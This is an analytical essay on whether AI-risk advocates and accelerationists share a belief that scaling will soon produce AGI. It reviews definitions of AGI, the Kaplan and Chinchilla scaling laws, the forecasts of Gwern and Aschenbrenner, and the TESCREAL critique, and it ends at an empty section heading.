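# Near-Term AGI from Scaling: Do AI-Risk Advocates and Accelerationists Hold the Same Belief?

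## AGI, scaling and the camps being compared

Critics of the AI debate often say that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up both believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near and that scaling will produce it. AGI means roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. If the critics are right, the loudest quarrel about AI is between two groups that agree on the main factual question, and anyone who doubts that AGI is close has reason to distrust both.

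Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, give an academic relative of the claim. They sort the debate into "transformationalists", who largely take for granted that AI development could soon reach AGI and transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to this. On their scheme a person who signs a warning about extinction and a person who expects paradise stand in the same camp. But they also observe that transformationalists disagree openly about when AGI will arrive, how it will arrive and whether it will be a blessing. "When" and "how" are exactly what the critics say both sides agree on. So the shared belief that Fisher and Severini describe is looser than the one the critics allege, and easier to establish. (Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go much further with TESCREAL, their acronym for seven ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of AGI.)

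### Why a date needs a definition

Fisher and Severini use "AGI" for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and admit they have nothing very precise in mind. Other people define the term precisely, and the decade in which they expect AGI depends on the definition they use.

In September 2026, Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* collected several definitions of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI has existed since language models appeared. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford made the case in a 2023 essay, because the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models could be general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who has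 worked on AGI since before companies took up the term, would require a system that learns and reasons better than a person after reading far less. Today's models fail that test badly because they need a large part of the internet as training text.

The forecast "AGI by 2028" puts AGI several years too late by Agüera y Arcas's standard, but by Bach's it is a bold prediction that engineers will find a much more efficient way for machines to learn.

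After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed a test made up of ten very different tasks, and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

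Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. On November 22, 2026, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, without saying which model he meant. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long-standing critic of such claims, replied that fully autonomous cars still do not exist, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk was responding to news about a mathematical proof and LeCun was talking about physical skill, so they could have this argument even if they agreed on every fact about current systems.

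### What "scaling" and "timeline" refer to

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. As Musser explains, doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Test-time compute is the computing power that a model uses while it answers, for example to work through a longer chain of reasoning before it replies. A developer pays for pretraining once but pays for test-time compute every time the model answers a question.

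A company can scale up any of these, so "scaling works" is ambiguous. It means something different for pretraining than for RL.

A second ambiguity is how much scaling is supposed to achieve. Big Technology (2025), in a profile of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes the "scaling laws" as more of an observation that performance improves predictably as computing power, data and model size increase. Technically, a scaling law is a fitted formula for a model's prediction error. The scaling hypothesis is the further claim that scaling up known methods is enough, or nearly enough, to reach AGI. A person can accept every published formula and still reject the hypothesis, because lower error at predicting text may not amount to general intelligence.

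A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI, or some related milestone, will arrive. Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years and report a median date, the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. A median of 2035 therefore leaves a 50% chance that AGI comes after 2035 or never. The median also doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. Someone with a median of 2045 might still see a 10% chance of AGI in the next three years, which is enough reason to campaign if they think AGI could kill everyone. Alarm about the near future is therefore weak evidence that someone thinks AGI is probably near.

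### Three groups with shared members

AI-risk advocates argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Accelerationists argue that people should develop AI faster and with few restraints. These two groups hold opposed views about policy. Frontier lab leaders run the companies that train the most capable models, or lead the research at those companies. They are grouped by their jobs rather than their views, and they include people on both sides of the policy disagreement.

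The clearest evidence of overlap is a one-sentence statement released by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on May 30, 2023, and signed by more than 350 scientists, researchers and executives (IT Brew, 2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not. The chief executives of three leading labs signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, and two co-founders of Musk's company xAI. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's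 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

The statement is good evidence that some people who build AI also worry about its risks, but it mentions no date or method for reaching AGI, so it doesn't show that they agree on either. One signatory could expect AGI in 2027 from larger language models, and another could expect it in 2080 from a method nobody has invented yet.

Amodei is building technology he warns about, and his confidence in scaling is a source of his fear. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Big Technology that Amodei looked at the technology at OpenAI and assumed it would work, and that anyone who assumes this can hardly avoid worrying about safety. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that a second idea behind Anthropic's founding was that scaling up a model does not specify its values, so safety needs separate work. This is the critics' strongest support, but it describes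 only one company's founders.

The labels people give one another are a poor guide to what they believe. "Doomer" is a term used mostly by opponents. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP that Africanews (2026) also carried, applies it to Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Amodei rejects the label. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer", he said on a podcast on July 30, 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. His father died in 2006 of an illness that became largely curable within a few years, and Amodei was angry because he takes the label to mean that he wants to hold such cures back. He still called for slower AI development in September 2026.

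"Accelerationist" has a different history, because its first users chose it for themselves. Anonymous accounts on the social network X launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 as a parody of effective altruism, which tries to measure how to do the most good. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* recounts this history and notes that in 2023 Forbes identified the physicist Guillaume Verdon as the man behind the best-known account. Journalists now use the word more widely. AFP lists the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Huang. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) separates effective accelerationists from a more nationalistic "tech right", in which it places Brockman, Andreessen and Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz. The three founded a political fund to back pro-AI candidates. Brockman,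 OpenAI's president, is thus funding efforts to defeat advocates of regulation, although the company's chief executive signed the extinction statement.

Some people do not fit neatly into one camp, and their positions can change, so any comparison has to specify the date of the views it uses. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* lists Altman and Musk as "shifted". Altman signed a statement on AI risk in 2023, had softened his position by mid-2025 and backed a slower pace in September 2026. Musk has long put the chance of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 percent, yet he founded xAI. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that humanity could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* set his warning beside politicians' demands for a pause.

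### Two beliefs, held separately

The scaling hypothesis is that known methods will lead to AGI if they are scaled up enough. Someone can accept it without believing that AGI is near, because the date also depends on how much scale is needed and how fast companies can reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI needed 10,000 times the computing power of today's largest training run. If companies quadrupled their computing power every year, they would get there in under seven years. If they increased it by only 50% a year, they would need about 23.

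Amodei holds both beliefs. Big Technology called him perhaps the purest believer in the scaling laws among AI research leaders, and he told the newsletter that he was among the most bullish about fast improvement. Hassabis shows how the two can separate. In October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he put AGI at 2028 or 2029. Yet in April he had listed what researchers still had to solve: models that go on learning after training, better memory, more reliable reasoning. His date is as near as almost anyone's, and it seems to rest partly on discoveries he expects people to make. (How far he is from Amodei depends on whether those problems yield to more of the same, which nobody can yet say.)

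It is harder to find clear examples of people who expect growth to lead to AGI but don't expect it soon. The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes close. He based his forecasts on exponential growth in computing and, according to Fisher and Severini, placed the Singularity, a merging of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s. But the Singularity is a larger event than AGI, and Kurzweil expected growth to continue because new technologies would replace exhausted ones, not because a single method would be scaled up. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) offers a clearer example. It argues that successive models will at some point exceed humans, and that argument can be sound even if the point is decades away.

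Someone can also fear AI while holding neither belief. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the most influential books on the danger, took its dates from surveys of experts and concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably come by mid-century, perhaps considerably sooner. Bostrom explicitly did not base this on Kurzweil's growth curves. AFP discusses LeCun alongside the accelerationists because he dismisses talk of existential danger, but he thinks human-level AI needs further breakthroughs. Sorting people only by whether they are worried would miss both men's views on scaling.

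### Four tests of agreement

Similar sentences from two camps do not establish a shared belief. Four questions help to tell real agreement from a resemblance.

1. Do the groups state the same claim? They would have to mean the same milestone, give it similar odds by a similar date, and expect it to come by the same route. Brockman's "we're there" and Hassabis's 2028 both sound like "soon", but if AGI already exists in Hassabis's sense, his forecast makes no sense.

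2. Do they hold it for the same reasons? One person may reach 2028 by extending a trend line and another by expecting a discovery. They agree about the year by coincidence, and the next piece of news can separate them.

3. Do they revise it on the same evidence? Reports in 2024 and 2025 that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped are a natural experiment here. People whose dates depended on pretraining should have moved them later or explained what would take its place. If one camp did so and the other carried on as before, scaling was doing different work in the two sets of beliefs.

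4. Do they act on it? Stated dates have audiences: Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Investments, career choices and campaigns cost more than interviews do. They are still awkward evidence, since a person who expects AGI in 2028 might found a company or lobby for a ban, depending on what he thinks AGI will do. The revealing cases are those in which somebody's conduct would be foolish if the date he gives were right.

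## The argument from scaling laws to a near date for AGI

The usual argument that scaling will soon produce AGI has four steps.

1. A language model's prediction error falls predictably as developers spend more computing power on training.
2. As the error falls, the model gains new abilities.
3. Enough of these abilities add up to AGI.
4. Computing power is growing fast enough for this to happen within a few years.

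The argument from scaling laws to a near date for AGI gets weaker with each step. Researchers have measured very carefully how error falls with scale. They have also recorded many new abilities, but nearly always after the abilities appeared, because no formula connects a given level of error to a given ability. The claim that these abilities will add up to AGI is conjecture. Predicting a date also requires forecasting spending, chips and research progress.

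### How prediction error falls with computing power

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. A parameter is an adjustable number inside the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, guided the project. Kaplan and his colleagues thank Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who both work on AI risk, so people worried about AI were close to this research from the start.

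The measure of error was the loss. The model is given a text it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 13.5%.

For well-planned training runs, Kaplan and colleagues found that

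L = (K / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the computing power spent on training and K is a constant that they fitted to their results. They found similar formulas for the number of parameters and the amount of data, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095. The compute formula held over eight orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The shape of the model barely mattered: they could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

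If a developer uses ten times as much compute, the formula multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. A loss of 2 becomes 1.78, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 13.5% to about 17%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, because 1 divided by 0.05 is 20. These figures are sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also derived an exponent of 0.054 from their other formulas, and with that value halving the loss takes only about 375,000 times as much compute.

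Those returns are poor, and the paper says they diminish, but their regularity encouraged people. A company can decide much more easily to pay for a tenfold larger run if it knows in advance how much the run will lower the loss.

### A floor under the loss, and a wrong recipe

Taken literally, the 2020 formula predicts that enough compute will bring the loss as close to zero as anyone likes. That can't be right, because text is partly unpredictable even for a perfect predictor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

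L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. It corresponds to the entropy of text, meaning the unpredictability that no model can remove.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training on limited text.
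- A, B, α and β are constants, which the researchers fitted along with E.

If E makes up more than half of a model's present loss, no amount of compute will halve that loss. The millionfold figure is therefore too optimistic for a model whose loss is already close to E.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget must choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase to enlarge the model. With ten times the budget, the model would be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the adjustments to a model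 are as training proceeds. The earlier team had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look less effective than they could have been.

DeepMind then tested this advice. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task tested. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. The whole industry had been building models with too many parameters for their training data, partly because developers relied on a scaling curve that was straight across eight orders of magnitude and drew the wrong conclusion about what to scale.

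The correction also resolved a contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had noticed in their formulas. Past around a trillion parameters, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the data formula allowed. They conjectured that language models might reach their maximum performance at this crossing. Gopher used about two-thirds of the compute they estimated for it, so the limit could have been near, though their estimate had a wide margin of error. But the contradiction came from adding data too slowly. If data grows with the square root of compute, the loss allowed by the 2020 data formula falls with compute at an exponent of 0.0475, and the crossing moves far out of reach.

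*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partially reconstructed the data behind the newer formula and challenged its confidence intervals. The interval for the exponent that governs model size ran from 0.454 to 0.455, which is remarkably narrow for a curve fitted to a few hundred training runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the rule of thumb from the original work, about 20 tokens per parameter, minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run.

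### What a lower loss buys

The loss is an average, so it doesn't show which abilities have improved. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the mistake, yet Gwern estimates that always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing at random, lowers a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A model could therefore fix a glaring fault with little change in its loss, or lower its loss by memorising more facts without getting better at reasoning.

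Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss leads to better performance on tasks that matter. The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher is one check, and on the whole it supports the scaling argument. Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also did worse on four of a second collection of 62 tasks, including mathematical induction and a test of logical argument. Each of these tests is small, so some of this is probably noise. Still, worse results in mathematics and logic are awkward for the argument that better text prediction leads to general ability.

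The strongest early evidence for the argument was GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Gwern was impressed because nobody had built this ability in. He also pointed out that it was hard to foresee from standard language benchmarks, and that as far as he knew nobody had predicted quantitatively when it would appear. He said he didn't know what another 30% fall in loss would bring.

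The sceptical GPT-3-era post *larger language models may disappoint you* lays out "the enthusiast's argument" from falling loss to AGI and disputes its conclusion. It predicted that larger models would be useful, and that people would make wonderful things with them, but that they wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, and little would come of it. Current models reason far better than the post predicted, but this is partly due to reinforcement learning, so it's hard to say how wrong the forecast was about larger pretrained models on their own.

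### Why scaling might be enough

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the historical case. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but as computing gets cheaper, a general method that can use more of it outperforms that program. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, and Sutton describes similar cases in speech recognition and computer vision.

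Sutton concludes that two kinds of method, search (trying out possibilities) and learning, seem to scale without limit. His claim is about which research programmes win in the long run. He gives no date for AGI and doesn't say that language models are the right way to get there. His essay even contains an argument against them, because he wants machines that can discover things as people do, rather than machines that contain what people have already discovered. A model trained on the internet contains an enormous number of those discoveries.

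Gwern went further with what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. He applies this to text because, he argues, prediction gets harder as a model improves. The model first learns that "e" is more common than "z", then learns words, then grammar, then which facts go together. To remove its last errors, it has to get right such things as whether a character is still alive or what ice cream does in a freezer. Gwern puts human performance at around 0.7 bits per character and argues that a model that matched it on every kind of text would have to understand what people understand.

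He admits that this felt like a magic trick. An ideal predictor would have to be intelligent, but that doesn't show that training will produce one. It might take more text than exists. Models might use up their capacity memorising facts, or the architecture might be wrong in some basic way. When he first met the ideas of scaling advocates in 2004, he thought they were doing something like numerology, and even in 2020 he expected the curves to bend before models reached GPT-3's size. He changed his mind because they didn't. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, two years later, he judged that the hypothesis had held up.

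Gwern also described a weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, especially Demis Hassabis. In this version, AGI needs a number of separate algorithms, roughly one for each thing a brain does, and each will scale once researchers invent it. Hassabis's 2026 list of unsolved problems fits this version. Gwern counted Amodei and Ilya Sutskever as supporters of the strong version.

### From orders of magnitude to a year

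In a footnote, Gwern guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the loss of a human reader, and used the scaling curve to estimate that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, a run would reach that level in 2027. Waiting for progress in hardware and algorithms to bring the price down to about $1 billion would take until 2038. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, though many people have since made similar ones more seriously.

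The compute estimate is uncertain, mostly because of its target, the human loss. Gwern found no measurement of human performance on the text in question, so he assumed a loss of 0.86. Had he assumed 1.0, the same formula would have given about 90,000 times GPT-3's compute instead of 2.2 million times, a difference of a factor of 24.

The best-known version of the argument, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, is more recent. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he then launched the 165-page series of essays alongside an investment fund for AGI, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He writes that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible," a conclusion he reaches by counting orders of magnitude, or "OOMs".

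Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the abstract of a talk, puts growth in training compute at about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2. Better algorithms, which get the same performance from less compute, add another half an order of magnitude. Together these make "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner adds gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks.

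Aschenbrenner compares the four years of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. Four more years of tenfold annual growth would give another factor of 10,000. His essay *From GPT-4 to AGI* says that another such jump could well take us to models as smart as PhDs or experts, able to work beside people as colleagues.

Aschenbrenner's counting is reasonable but very uncertain, since he allows for three to six further orders of magnitude of effective compute by 2027. With Kaplan's exponent, three would cut the loss by about 29% and six would cut it by half. The weak point is the comparison to school ages, a metaphor that the argument relies on to get from compute to AGI. Nobody has shown that equal steps in effective compute correspond to equal steps in growing up, and GPT-4 was never much like a high-schooler. It had more legal knowledge than any teenager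 but made mistakes that few teenagers would make.

The growth rate matters just as much. The table shows when compute would reach Gwern's target of 2.2 million times GPT-3's, starting from 2020, at different growth rates. The two middle rows are this report's own calculations. The fourfold rate is close to the growth in compute for leading training runs in recent years.

| Assumption about growth | Time needed | Year |
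|---|---|---|
| The largest runs double every 3.4 months (Gwern) | 6.3 years | 2027 |
| Effective compute grows tenfold a year (Aschenbrenner) | 6.3 years | late 2026 |
| Compute grows fourfold a year, with no help from algorithms | 10.5 years | about 2030 |
| Costs halve every 16 months until a run costs about $1 billion (Gwern) | about 18 years | 2038 |

These people extrapolate the same curve to the same target, but their dates can still differ by more than a decade. Gwern's and Aschenbrenner's 2027 dates also rest on different assumptions. Gwern's required spending on compute to grow explosively, whereas Aschenbrenner attributes half of his projected growth to better algorithms.

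Limits on spending also explain why these dates tend to fall before about 2030. Two more tenfold increases in scale would raise the cost of a training run from $10 billion to $1 trillion, unless better chips or algorithms offset the increase. Growth can't continue at recent rates much beyond the end of the decade. Someone who trusts the scaling argument should therefore expect either AGI fairly soon or a slowdown in progress, and should consider AGI less likely to arrive in the years just after the decade ends.

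*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to extrapolation as such. In the comments, the poster recalls a joke forecast from The Economist in 2006, which extended recent trends to predict a razor with 14 blades by 2010. The joke is a fair criticism of anyone who relies only on a trend. Scaling enthusiasts have a little more, since they can say what drives the loss down, but they have much less to say about why new abilities should keep appearing at the same pace.

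### Too little text, and models that stop learning

Under the Chinchilla formula, a shortage of text limits how far the loss can fall. If D stays fixed while N grows without limit, the loss approaches E + B/D^β, which is above the floor E, so more compute has to come with more data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that an optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times what Chinchilla used, and they expected larger datasets to help only if the quality was high. Aschenbrenner also treats data as a significant source of uncertainty.

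Developers have several ways around this. They can train on the same text more than once, although the Chinchilla experiments didn't repeat text, so the formula doesn't predict how well that works. They can add images and video. They can also have a model produce its own data. For example, the model attempts 100,000 mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the next model on the correct solutions. This last method is the most promising because it yields complete chains of reasoning, which people rarely write down. It works best where a program can check the answer, which isn't possible in many parts of life.

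Another objection is that language models stop learning after training, because developers freeze their parameters before release. An employee six months into a job knows things that no manual contains, while a language model begins each task with only what it had on the day of release and whatever fits in its prompt. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that training a system to imitate people cannot make it learn continually as people do, and he doubts that later stages of training can fix this.

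Enthusiasts reply that GPT-3 already learned new tasks from its prompt, that reinforcement learning goes beyond imitation, and that companies have had little reason to work on continual learning while ordinary scaling worked so well. I find the last point the most persuasive reason to expect progress, but those who make it concede that continual learning needs work beyond ordinary scaling.

If continual learning needs a new method, the date of AGI depends on when someone finds that method, and scaling laws don't predict when that will happen.

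### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun objects that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. His example in 2022 was that if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly within about a year.

LeCun's example failed, but the argument behind it is broader. People learn how objects behave by watching and handling them, and a correct sentence about a table is weak evidence that a model could clear one. LeCun has not changed his mind, and Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The failure of his example does show that it is risky to argue against language models by predicting that they will never do a specific thing.

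The post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* had the same problem. It relied on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, on which every model from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 had scored at or near zero. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, using its like-for-like measure. The foundation does not claim that this score makes the model an AGI, and the post had already said that even a perfect score would not.

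### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In 2024, amid reports that larger pretraining runs were disappointing, OpenAI made o1 from an existing model, GPT-4o, by reinforcing chains of reasoning that ended in a correct answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer, o1 scored about 70%, whereas GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing.

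OpenAI also found that o1 solved more coding problems when it had longer to think. Accuracy rose by roughly equal amounts each time the thinking time was multiplied by the same factor, over a range of about a hundredfold. As in the older scaling laws, steady gains require exponentially growing compute. But those laws predict loss, while this result measures the share of problems solved, which can't go above 100%. When a model reaches the top of one test, researchers have to write a harder one, so they have no single limit, equivalent to E, for judging how much improvement is left.

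The early gains were also cheap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose reinforcement-learning stage probably cost only about $1 million in compute. A large company could immediately spend a thousand times as much, so progress could be very fast for a while. But it can make that jump only once, because reinforcement learning would then cost as much as the largest pretraining runs and have to compete with them for the same chips.

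Results in mathematics have improved greatly since then. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its o3 model could solve about 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Progress on problems with checkable answers therefore continued despite the slowdown in pretraining, though we can't tell from a test score how much of it came from reinforcement learning, longer thinking or a better pretrained model.

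Whether this supports the scaling hypothesis depends on the version. It fits Sutton's well, because reinforcement learning is learning and a long chain of reasoning is a kind of search. It also gives some support to Gwern's. In 2020 he imagined a much larger pretrained model serving as the backbone of a reinforcement-learning agent that worked on thousands of tasks, including coding, and in October 2025 he added a note that this was roughly what had happened. Aschenbrenner had allowed for such changes under "unhobbling".

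The simplest version of the argument, in which a developer enlarges pretraining until it produces AGI, has lost ground. This makes AGI harder to date, because that version also has the best measurements behind it. Kaplan's curve describes the loss on text and can't be used to predict how many more problems a model will solve after ten times as much reinforcement learning. A forecaster who now expects AGI by 2028 from "scaling" is extrapolating mainly from about two years of results, most of them in mathematics, science and code.

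## The claim that risk advocates and accelerationists share one ideology

Scaling curves are one explanation for why so many people in AI expect AGI soon. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a historical explanation in a 2024 paper in First Monday. They argue that the race to build AGI grew out of seven older ideologies, which they call the "TESCREAL bundle", and that both the people who fear AGI and the people who want it sooner come from that tradition.

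If the claim is right, it matters for forecasting, because agreement is good evidence only when people reach it separately. For example, if an AI-risk advocate and an accelerationist both expect AGI by 2030 because they picked up the idea at the same conferences, forecasters should count their predictions as one piece of evidence.

### The seven ideologies

According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle* draws on the writings of the movement's leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and historians' work on eugenics and transhumanism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic digest of the paper, describes the seven ideologies roughly as follows.

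- Transhumanism, a movement since the late 1980s, holds that people should use technology to transform their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism (1988) is a libertarian version of transhumanism that hopes for limitless growth in intelligence, order and lifespan.
- Singularitarianism (1991) is the expectation that self-improving AI will surpass people and cause a rupture in human history.
- Cosmism (2010) holds that our descendants, many of them digital, should spread through the universe and redesign it.
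- Rationalism (2009) is a community around the blog LessWrong. Its members try to reason better, and many of them concluded that AI was the most important thing to work on.
- Effective altruism (2011) uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism (late 2010s) gives great moral weight to the effects of our actions on the far future.

Only singularitarianism is mainly a prediction about AI, and its two best-known adherents gave different dates for the Singularity. Ray Kurzweil predicted 2045, while Eliezer Yudkowsky once predicted 2025. Longtermism, if anything, makes the date less important. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2019 that we can often evaluate an action without considering its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Someone who reasons this way has good reason to care about AGI even if it arrives in 2120.

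Jaiswal lists four properties that Gebru and Torres say the ideologies share: a common history with overlapping communities, a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry. The list does not include a date for AGI. Gebru and Torres trace the ideologies to the eugenics movement, and much of their criticism concerns that origin and the harm that present AI systems do. Those charges are serious, but they have no bearing on when AGI will arrive or who expects it.

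### Torres and Zuckerman on the two camps

Torres applied the argument to effective accelerationism (e/acc) in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet across, with e/acc about an inch from effective altruism and AI ethics about three feet from both. Torres describes the disagreement between e/acc and effective altruism as a "family dispute" over how dangerous AGI is, and therefore whether governments should restrain it. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero".

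There is good evidence that the two ideologies are similar. Both groups want civilisation to spread into space, and both fear stagnation. Verdon named his company Extropic, after the Extropians' favourite word, and has said that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things". Among risk advocates, Yudkowsky's institute originally aimed to accelerate progress towards AI. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days while Altman was out, described himself as a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI.

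This is convincing about their attitude to technology in general. But Shear makes an exception for AGI, and the question here is when AGI will arrive. Torres's own evidence shows that people from this background can think doom almost impossible or almost certain. If they can disagree that much about what AGI will do, it would be strange to infer from their shared background that they agree about when it will arrive.

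Some of the resemblance is also satire. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes e/acc as clearer about what it opposes, namely AI safety and effective altruism, than about what it favours, and calls its name a jab at effective altruism. Torres counts the borrowed word "effective" as a sign of kinship, but it is weak evidence because a parody has to borrow its target's vocabulary.

In Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, Ethan Zuckerman says doomers and accelerationists share a different belief. Both sincerely think that what they propose could affect the future of countless people. He gives no date for AGI and does not discuss scaling. He calls killer AIs a "distant danger" and wants more attention for nearer ones, such as biased training data. According to Zuckerman, MacAskill thinks that even a small chance of AI destroying future generations deserves as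 much effort as climate change. Someone could accept that argument without thinking AGI is near, or even likely.

### Who funded whom

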